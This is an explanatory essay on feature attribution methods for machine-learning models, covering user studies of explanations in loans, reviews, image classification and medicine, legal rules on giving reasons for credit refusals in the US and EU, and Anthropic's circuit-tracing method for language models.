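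For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI alone. Adding highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The other two tasks also showed no significant benefit from explanations, even when an expert had written them.

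For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes and had learned to be wary.

The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers. This bears on the choice between full and selected lists, because a list of only the factors that support a decision reads like an argument for it. For the refused loan applicant, such a list would include missed payments and debt ratio but leave out income, job length and savings. In a pilot with beer reviews, showing the evidence for both answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it also lost some of the benefit when the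 advice was right. In the main experiment, neither display led to significantly better decisions overall.

How useful people found the AI again did not match how accurate their decisions were. With beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when an expert had chosen the highlights and the display showed both sides in doubtful cases. Only 57% found it useful when they saw just the confidence score, although their decisions were about as accurate.

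### Heatmaps compared with similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 members of the public to check an image classifier's labels for photographs. Half checked photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection covering 1,000 categories, and half checked photographs of dogs labelled by breed. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

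The table gives the share of labels that people judged correctly. Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best support the label.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

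On ImageNet, similar pictures helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. There were no significant differences between the heatmaps, including the one that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar pictures than with only the confidence score.

These figures come from a deliberately hard test. The classifier was wrong about two thirds of the pictures, half of them because the researchers had altered the pixels slightly to fool it. Most of the explanations made people accept more of the classifier's labels, which lowers their scores when most of the labels are wrong.

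Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on ordinary photographs, where the classifier is usually right. On ImageNet, a simple rule of accepting every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People with the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. Heatmaps may well help with everyday objects, but people also beat the rule with the heatmap that ignored the classifier. This suggests that they gained from looking harder at the object rather than from learning what drove the label.

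On ordinary dog pictures, the rule scored 81.1%. People did worse than the rule both with the confidence score alone and with any of the heatmaps, so the heatmaps cannot fully explain the shortfall. Only people shown the similar pictures beat the rule, scoring 82.9%. Most participants knew little about dog breeds, and a heatmap that highlights a dog's head is little use to someone who doesn't know what the breed's head should look like.

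In a smaller test, six machine-learning researchers who were shown similar pictures averaged 76.7%, and five who were shown Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. These groups are tiny, but their results don't suggest that heatmaps are more useful to people who know how they work.

The experiment also casts doubt on the common shortcut of evaluating heatmaps by checking by computer whether they fall on the object named in the label. Nguyen and colleagues found that scores from this check had a correlation of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy. For example, a heatmap can cover a dog perfectly without helping people decide whether it is a Gordon setter.

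### Choosing the better of two models

Attributions might be more useful for judging a whole model than for checking its decisions one at a time. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested this with 796 people and pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants saw bar charts of the factors behind each model's prediction and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. The New York model was the right answer because the researchers tested both models on New York listings.

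A placebo group that saw bars of random length chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people who saw SHAP scores and 50.9% for people who saw the coefficients of a linear model.

The placebo group probably did better than chance because the screen also showed how far each model's prediction was from the actual price. Participants were warned not to rely on this, but always choosing the model with the smaller error would have given the right answer for five of the ten listings in one version of the data and six of the ten in the other. The placebo group's accuracy on those versions was 49.5% and 60.2%, respectively. SHAP users reached 52.6% and 69.5%, so the SHAP scores seem to have added about three percentage points in the first version and nine in the second.

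The charts showed between one and 19 factors, and the number had no detectable effect on people's choices. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, eight coefficients made the model harder to predict than two did. The tasks explain much of the difference, since people comparing two models could look at just the longest bars. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether novices could pick the more accurate model from a ranking of factors.

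### Looking for a fault

A shortcut, or spurious cue, is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays. A model that relies on one can pass ordinary tests and fail elsewhere, so people most need to see what drives the output in these cases.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw pictures with the classifier's labels and heatmaps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

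For a properly trained classifier, the median ratings with the three methods were 4, 4 and 3. For a classifier trained on wrong labels, they were 1, 2 and 1. But people said they had judged this classifier mainly by its labels, which were visibly wrong, so they would have caught the fault without a heatmap. For a classifier that relied on the background, the ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Most people noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but some of them still recommended the classifier.

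Those testers saw images that contained the suspicious backgrounds, but in practice people may not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared a group that was warned about possible shortcuts with one that wasn't. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, used the same rating scale. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, while others saw the training pictures that had most influenced an output, or scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts, such as stripes.

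| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who received a warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective against unknown shortcuts, which is fair if the aim is to stop a faulty model from being released. But "ineffective" slightly understates the effect of the heatmaps. People who saw them rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, with or without a warning, while people with no explanation did not rate it lower. Still, a rating of 3 is noncommittal, and a company could easily release a model that received it.

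Heatmaps also raised false alarms in computer tests on X-rays and dog pictures. They highlighted an added tag even when the model did not depend on it, much as they highlighted watermarks in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues advise using attributions to check a shortcut that someone already suspects, on images that contain it. Even then, a highlighted tag would need a follow-up test, such as removing the tag to see whether the output changes.

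*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods on unknown shortcuts and argues that some methods may detect them after all. This is a useful challenge to the computer tests, but people can overlook a difference that a formula detects. Shortcuts may also be easier to spot in text than in images. In the LIME example, a reader could see that "Posting" was a strange reason to call a text atheist, whereas a blurred background comes with no word that would make it look strange.

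### Recent experiments with loans and clinicians

Newer experiments have not reversed these findings. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications with different kinds of AI help. Feature attributions did not make their decisions more accurate than the other kinds of help did. Explanations of what would have changed the AI's decision did improve overall accuracy, mainly by leading people to follow the AI when it was right, although participants found them harder to understand. People also relied on the AI more when its stated confidence was high.

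*Comparison of shap and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice, which came either alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation. This suggests that doctors given only a list of scores still have to translate those scores into medical reasons.

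However, the experiment measured acceptance rather than whether the decisions were right. More acceptance is good only if the advice is good, and doctors can accept advice too readily. In a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska studied ten clinicians who used SHAP and two other tools to decide whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. They followed the system 86% of the time, although it had classified only half of the cases correctly. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a later paper from the same project, warns against generalising from so few people. Orlowska's study compared explanations with each other, so the clinicians might have trusted the system just as much without any.

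Other recent medical work suggests the same danger with explanations that are not attributions. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in August 2026, tested AI advice about skin conditions on family doctors and members of the public, with or without a written explanation or similar pictures. The effects differed between the two groups. The trade publication DHInsights reports that explanations could be strikingly persuasive and sometimes did more harm than good.

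Doctors also differ from each other. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found such differences among ten sonographers who used an AI to estimate the age of a fetus. It also describes earlier work where explanations of wrong predictions led clinicians to choose worse antidepressants, and other work where explanations of X-rays helped only non-experts. An average over a mixed group of doctors can therefore hide both benefit and harm.

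There are some successes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 11 of 57 studies reported clinicians trusting AI about as much as they should. In one of the 11, which varied whether the AI's advice was correct, clinicians given explanations were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. A hospital should want this kind of evidence before it adds SHAP plots to its software, because acceptance rates don't show whether clinicians are accepting the right advice.

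### Why an ideal reasoner would not need the explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman ask how much an explanation could possibly improve a decision. They start with an imaginary reasoner who knows how every fact and prediction relates to the outcome, and who always makes the best choice. If this reasoner sees some information V, the expected score is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

Here s is the unknown state of the world, such as whether an applicant will repay, a is an action, such as approving the loan, and u(a, s) is the payoff. The formula gives the average payoff from working out the probability of each state from V and choosing the action with the highest expected payoff in each case. No real person with the same information can get a higher payoff on average.

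The main theorem says that an explanation adds nothing for this reasoner. If X is the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z an explanation computed from those two, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The loan table shows why. The lender's model and its average applicant are fixed, so anyone with the refused applicant's eight facts and score of 47 gets the same eight contributions. Suppose 40% of these people repay. The table is identical for all of them, so it can't separate those more likely to repay from those less likely. The estimate stays at 40%, and the best decision stays the same. This follows from the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing information can never make it more useful to an ideal decision-maker.

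Explanations can still be useful under the theorem, but only by making information easier to use. The same reasoning applies to the model's predictions. Someone who sees every fact the model used and reasons perfectly doesn't need the model, yet real people do benefit from its predictions.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could help. Some people read the facts imperfectly, and an explanation can direct them to the ones that matter. Others know the facts but struggle to combine them, and an explanation can help them judge whether to trust the prediction, for example by showing whether it rests on factors they consider relevant. Both groups need some knowledge of how the facts relate to the outcome. Without it, they have no basis for judging the explanation, unless it directly states something like the probability that the prediction is right. This is consistent with the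 trouble people had with dog breeds.

The theorem assumes that the input and the prediction determine the explanation. That is true for an officer using one known model, but not for an auditor who doesn't know which model the lender uses. Suppose two models both give the applicant 47, and only one of them uses region. The auditor can't tell from the facts and the score which model produced the decision, but can tell from an accurate table of contributions. Attributions can therefore give even an ideal reasoner new information about the model itself.

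### How much of the benefit comes from the scores

Guo and colleagues used this framework to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with an AI's help. The other was the experiment by Bansal's team, from which Guo's team used the beer and book reviews. The table shows how much each explanation changed people's accuracy, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

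| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap over the words | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deceptive reviews | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Beer and book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to +0.01 | All within −0.03 to +0.02 |

Highlighting words by their attribution scores raised accuracy by ten points, one of the larger gains for attributions, but highlighting random words raised it by seven. Only about three points can be credited to the scores, and even that is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. The random highlights may have made people read more carefully. They may also have made the AI's advice look better supported, so that people followed it more often. That would have raised accuracy because AIs tend to be much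 better than people at this task.

People could already judge the text of beer and book reviews well, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that their unaided decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the lack of benefit before running the experiment. They advise testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that cover what those people miss. A lender, for example, would find out which factors its officers already weigh correctly before deciding which ones to show them.

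### An audit with one to five features

The same framework can test whether a longer list helps someone investigate a model. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless comments. The task was to tell from a prompt and a response whether the response came from the model trained on toxic comments. Some versions of the task also listed one to five of the model's most important internal features. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. A larger language model, Qwen3-14B, described each pattern in words.

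The amount of useful information in the list rose up to three features and then levelled off. An ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing from the fourth and fifth. But measured accuracy kept improving:

| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A list that repeats some information may therefore work better than the shortest complete list, since a repeated hint can help a reader who missed it the first time. The gains were still small compared with what the features made possible, and Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that readers need training to use the features.

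However, Qwen3-14B made all the decisions in place of human readers. People might lose interest or skip ahead when given five descriptions, so the steady gains from one to five features may not carry over to them. The experiments also didn't test lists longer than five, so we don't know where the gains would stop.

### Whether decisions are a fair test of understanding

A null result in these experiments is weak evidence that people misunderstood the attributions. Someone reading a beer review might understand the highlights perfectly and gain nothing because the review was already clear. A positive result is also weak evidence that people understood the model, since someone judging a hotel review might gain seven points from random highlights that explain nothing.

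Bansal's team measured people's decisions because testing whether people can predict an AI's outputs can mislead researchers about which explanations improve teamwork. They are right, but this also means neither test can replace the other. A hospital deciding whether to install SHAP plots should measure decisions, while a regulator who wants to know whether doctors understand the system should test whether they can predict its outputs.

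The framework of Guo and colleagues partly avoids the problem, because the unknown state can be a fact about the model. An experimenter could ask a loan officer how likely the model would be to approve the refused applicant if the debt ratio were average. The model would still refuse, with a score of 56. If the officer gives a probability p of approval, the officer could receive 1 − p² points when the model would refuse and 1 − (1 − p)² points when it would approve. Under this rule, people earn the most points on average by reporting what they believe. Predicting a model's output is then a decision problem, and researchers can compare people's performance with the best possible performance.

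By this standard, the experiments on choosing and debugging models are better tests of understanding than those on reviews and dog breeds, because their right answers are facts about the model. The theoretical case for a fuller list is also strongest in these experiments, since an auditor can learn something new from attributions. Yet novices gained only a few points from SHAP, and testers who saw heatmaps of a faulty classifier mostly hesitated instead of rejecting it.

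One use of a full list is to reveal faults that nobody thought to ask about, and even a well-chosen question doesn't test this. To measure it, researchers would have to plant several different faults without telling participants, then count how many faults participants find with a full list, a short list and no list.

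## Surveys, interviews and legal rules on how many reasons to give

Designers and lawmakers have had to decide how many reasons to give people without waiting for experiments to settle the question. Designers usually ask users what they want, while legislatures and courts have specified what lenders must tell rejected applicants.

### What users say about attribution charts

For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of machine learning. The participants considered situations such as pricing a house or checking their risk of diabetes, then picked the most useful explanations from a set of printed cards. All found it easy to read bars showing how much each factor contributed, and they picked the bars 143 times out of 248.

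A few participants wanted to see less and suggested showing only the ranking, with scores available on request, or letting users hide factors below a chosen cut-off. One argued that people don't need to see the weak factors and that hiding them would reduce mental effort.

Some participants misread the explanations even though they were easy to read. One saw that body weight had a higher score than exercise and decided to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day, but contribution scores can't support a choice like that. Another planned to work on blood sugar and ignore calories, which had a smaller effect, although the two are related. Leaving calories out of the explanation would have made this mistake even easier to make.

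Cards with fuller explanations were less popular. Only a few people could correctly read a chart of how two factors interact, and one participant said that a separate graph for every factor would overload the page and tire people out. The researchers filled the cards with placeholder content instead of a real model's explanations, so the interviews show which formats people can read and like but don't test whether people understood a model.

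Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from three kinds of network. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to fool the network, and the third added a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps. Students scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

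| Training | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students preferred maps with fewer scattered pixels, though not simply the sparsest ones. Some complained that the maps from plain adversarial training missed structure around the object. When the students compared all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand.

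The trust ratings are less reassuring, because students put the least trust in the networks that were right most often on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool, but students couldn't see that from a gradient map. They seem to have based their trust on how tidy the map looked.

Experts and novices may also want different amounts of detail. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, had ten novices and ten machine-learning experts use three explanation tools in software for building models without programming. The tools showed SHAP scores for one case, the effect of varying a single factor, and how much a model's performance fell when one factor's values were shuffled. Novices tended to rate the explanations useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts were more critical of their detail and completeness. The overall difference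 between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), and the novices had little basis for judging accuracy.

### What a higher rating measures

Adding a sentence or two of text may improve people's sense of understanding more than adding factors would. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people seven charts from published work, including heatmaps, a LIME list and two kinds of SHAP chart. Everyone saw each chart both alone and with text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. The text explained what the chart was, how to read it and what it meant in that case.

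With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose most, by about half a point, for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The text for that heatmap included a warning that it showed where the model had found a problem but not what the problem was, a limitation that also caused many people to fail in the experiment with curves.

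But the text also promoted the system, because the researchers had told the language model to include accuracy improvements where it could. The circuit-board text reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could trust the prediction more because of that figure without learning anything about how the model worked. Truss and colleagues did not test whether people could predict the model's outputs or catch its mistakes, so the text may have improved their understanding or only their confidence.

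All of these studies measured opinions. In controlled tests, people's sense of understanding has repeatedly been a poor guide to what they can do. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a similar split in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 papers with user studies from the previous five years. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood more, but had mixed effects on trust and on objective measures such as forward simulation.

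The survey covers many kinds of explanation, so its results can't settle the question for attributions alone. By its classification, 22 of the papers measured perceived understanding and 25 measured objective understanding, but only nine measured both, so researchers can rarely compare the two directly.

### Data scientists and nurses

Even people who build models for a living can struggle with a full list of factors. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two explanation tools, SHAP and a display of an additive model, to look for common problems in data and models, then surveyed 197 more. The data scientists misused both tools and trusted them too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

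The additive model's charts show exactly what it computes, so unfaithful scores can't explain the misreadings. This weakens the case that better attributions will solve the problem. Experts may still gain something from a full list, but a lender can't assume that staff who have seen all of a model's factors understand it.

Professionals outside computer science often want a different kind of reason. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, give the example of a system that recommends changing a patient's medication and shows scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. They argue that these scores may help someone validate the model, but that a practitioner needs to know why the change makes clinical sense for this patient. They propose using language models to supply such explanations, drawing on observations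 and interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and interviews with six AI experts.

Twelve people are enough to identify a need but too few to show that the proposal meets it. Giving readers the reasons that make most sense to them can also mislead them. A language model could write an excellent medical argument for the new dose even if the system had recommended it because of an error in the patient's record. The researchers recognise that explanations need to stay faithful to how the system reached its decision, and the attribution scores would still be useful for checking that they do.

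### Four reasons for a refused loan

US lenders were sending people short lists of reasons long before researchers studied such lists. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It offers no evidence for choosing four. A separate law on credit reports also requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered any credit score they used, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. Those factors don't count as the lender's own reasons, so an applicant may receive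 two short lists about one refusal.

Under the commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and a lender can't drop a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if nobody can see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

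Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the reasons. Under the commentary, they can compare an applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose that people who just pass the hypothetical lender's test, with 60 points, have typically missed two payments and made as many recent enquiries as the refused applicant. The table shows where the refused applicant falls behind each group.

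| Factor | Points below the average applicant | Points below people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 14 | 7 |
| Debt ratio | 9 | 8 |
| Account age | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2 | 0 |
| Region | 1 | 1 |

With the first comparison, the top four reasons are missed payments, debt ratio, account age and recent enquiries. With the second, debt ratio comes first and region replaces recent enquiries. Whether an applicant learns from a four-reason notice that the model uses region depends on which comparison the lender chooses. This is the same problem of choosing a baseline, but here the regulator has approved more than one.

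Both comparisons require a model that gives each factor its own score. A neural network doesn't do this, so the lender would need an attribution method, and using some of these methods could break the rules. For example, conditional Shapley values can give credit to a factor that the model never uses, and the lender could hardly say it had scored that factor.

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In 2023, it added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The circulars interpret the law for the agencies that enforce it, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

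### Why an algorithm is not an explanation

European law starts from a person's ability to contest a decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what that means in practice.

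The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a summary on the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, adds that neither complex formulas nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient.

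The court therefore rejected the idea that explaining a decision means disclosing everything behind it. A full printout of ResNet's parameters and operations would plainly fail this test. The lender's formula has only eight weights, but it might still mean little to an applicant who doesn't know the average values or how to use them.

If the ruling means that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used, the lender would seemingly have to name all eight factors, including region, even if it described the effects of only a few. That is more than a US notice of four reasons requires.

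The CJEU also suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the refused applicant that an average number of missed payments would have raised the score to 61, enough for approval. The lender can read this from its table, but with a neural network it would have to rerun the model on changed inputs.

This kind of answer gives applicants more of what they need to act or object than a list of names does. But people still find questions about changes harder than questions about predictions. Neither the American commentary nor the European ruling requires companies to test whether applicants understand what they receive.

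### The main elements of a decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* compares its wording with that of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers decisions that organisations make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, when the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It requires clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

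Systems that assess creditworthiness are generally on the high-risk list, so Article 86 could help an applicant whom a loan officer refused after consulting a model. The GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover that case. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The phrase "main elements" seems to describe a selected explanation more than a complete causal attribution, but the article doesn't specify how many elements are enough.

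Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86. Because Article 86 covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, postponing the rules that define those systems could also delay the article's practical effect.

France has gone further for decisions by public bodies. A 2016 law entitles people to ask how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, what data it processed and where the data came from. The public body must also disclose the operations the algorithm carried out and its parameters, with their weights where appropriate, as applied to that person's case. For a simple points system, this would come close to giving the applicant the full loan table.

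Molnar's exception for laws that require every influencing feature therefore fits some legal duties better than others. The French rule requires something like a full account. The GDPR ruling requires disclosure of all the data used, but how they were used need only be described intelligibly. The American rule requires only the principal reasons.

### One layer for the applicant and another for the auditor

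Treating informing a person and auditing a system as separate jobs resolves part of the disagreement. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes this distinction. Its *What goes into an explanation?* says the primary aim is to justify a particular result to the individual it affects, and separately mentions information for auditors and the people who use the system. The ICO's *Explaining AI decisions part 2* tells organisations to choose which explanations to prioritise according to the field, the use and the effect on the person.

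An auditor needs information that would be of little use on any single notice. Suppose 40 applicants from one district score 59, one point short of approval, and each lost a point because of region. Region made the difference in all 40 refusals, but it might rank fifth or lower every time, so an auditor who read only notices listing four reasons would never see it. With the full table for every applicant, the auditor could recalculate each score without the deduction for region and count how many decisions changed.

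Layered disclosure is meant to serve both readers. The lender might first give the refused applicant one to four reasons and describe a change that would have reversed the decision. It would provide all eight contributions on request, and an auditor or regulator could examine the model and its data.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling creates a layer of this kind for trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's secrets, but the CJEU held that a country can't have such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This protects people from companies that simply declare their models confidential, but the process starts with a dispute, which most people never raise.

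Few people may open the second layer. One participant interviewed by Jin and colleagues liked the idea of clicking on a factor for more detail but did not think everyone would do it. Applicants also have little reason to ask about region if the notice never mentions it. The lender could reduce this problem by naming all eight factors at the start and giving the effects of only the largest. A list of eight names is quick to read, and it would let applicants notice a factor they consider unfair.

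There is little evidence on whether layers help people understand more. In the study by Abarca and colleagues, half of the participants generated and analysed the three kinds of explanation one after another, and half worked with them together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with ten people in each, only a large difference would have shown up. The study didn't test whether either group understood the model better.

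If data scientists misread exact charts, auditors may misread the inner layer too. A regulator that receives thousands of SHAP scores for a neural network has a longer list of factors, but the list isn't necessarily more accurate. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale have argued that auditors could instead test a system from the outside by examining its inputs and outputs. This would reveal the effect of region on the 40 applicants without anyone having to interpret an attribution. But outside tests can't always identify which factor caused a decision, as with Alice at the Old Boys' Club Bank, so an auditor may also need to see the steps inside the system.

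## Tracing causes inside language models

A language model has far more internal steps than the Old Boys' Club Bank, since a prompt passes through many layers of computation before the model produces each word. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for listing those steps and drawing them as an attribution graph. Most of the evidence on whether such graphs help people comes from researchers describing their own use of the method, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

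### How circuit tracing builds a graph

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its layers contain two main kinds of component. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and blocks of artificial neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Single neurons make poor entries in a list of causes, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trace influence through a more readable substitute:

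1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of every MLP block. Its units, called features, often correspond to a recognisable word or idea, and only a few are active at a time. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record which positions attention drew information from. They hold this pattern fixed, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's.
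3. They compute the direct influence of each active feature on each later one, which is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The influences on a feature add up to its total input.
4. They prune the graph by deleting the features and connections that contribute least to the output.
5. They label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they make more likely.
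6. They group features that play the same role into supernodes. In a prompt that called for an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different ways. All that mattered for the acronym was the letter D, so the researchers merged them.

The third step resembles the lender's formula, where a contribution is a weight times a value. The weights between features are a kind of gradient. They hold for only one prompt, because they depend on where attention moved information.

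The corrections in the second step make the substitute's output match the original's exactly, but as with the sum-to-output property, a correct total does not prove that the separate entries are right. Without the corrections, the best substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, on a test that left out the most predictable tokens. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence other parts of the graph but which nobody can interpret or trace further back.

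### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

The graph showed two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both fed into features that promote the word "Austin". The other route was a direct connection.

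The researchers then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer, so the result is good evidence that the Texas step was a real cause. A saliency map could not have revealed this step, because the word "Texas" is not in the prompt.

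The finding also holds in a model from outside Anthropic. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues across five organisations, reports both the two-step route and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

These tests are somewhat less strict than they look. To change the output, researchers often have to push features well outside their normal range, and they usually pick the layers where the change has the largest effect. The design also guarantees some of the direct effects between features, which is why Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues rely mostly on changes in the model's actual answers. Ameisen's team ran a broader check on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn. The influence shown in the graph correlated well (0.72) with the real effect on later features. But when the team made the same change in the substitute model and the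 original, their responses differed more with each successive layer. The tests therefore support the main route from Dallas to Austin better than they support the thousands of smaller connections around it.

### Millions of connections

Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning with the default settings keeps about 1 in 10 nodes (tokens, features, errors and outputs) and about 1 in 500 connections. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

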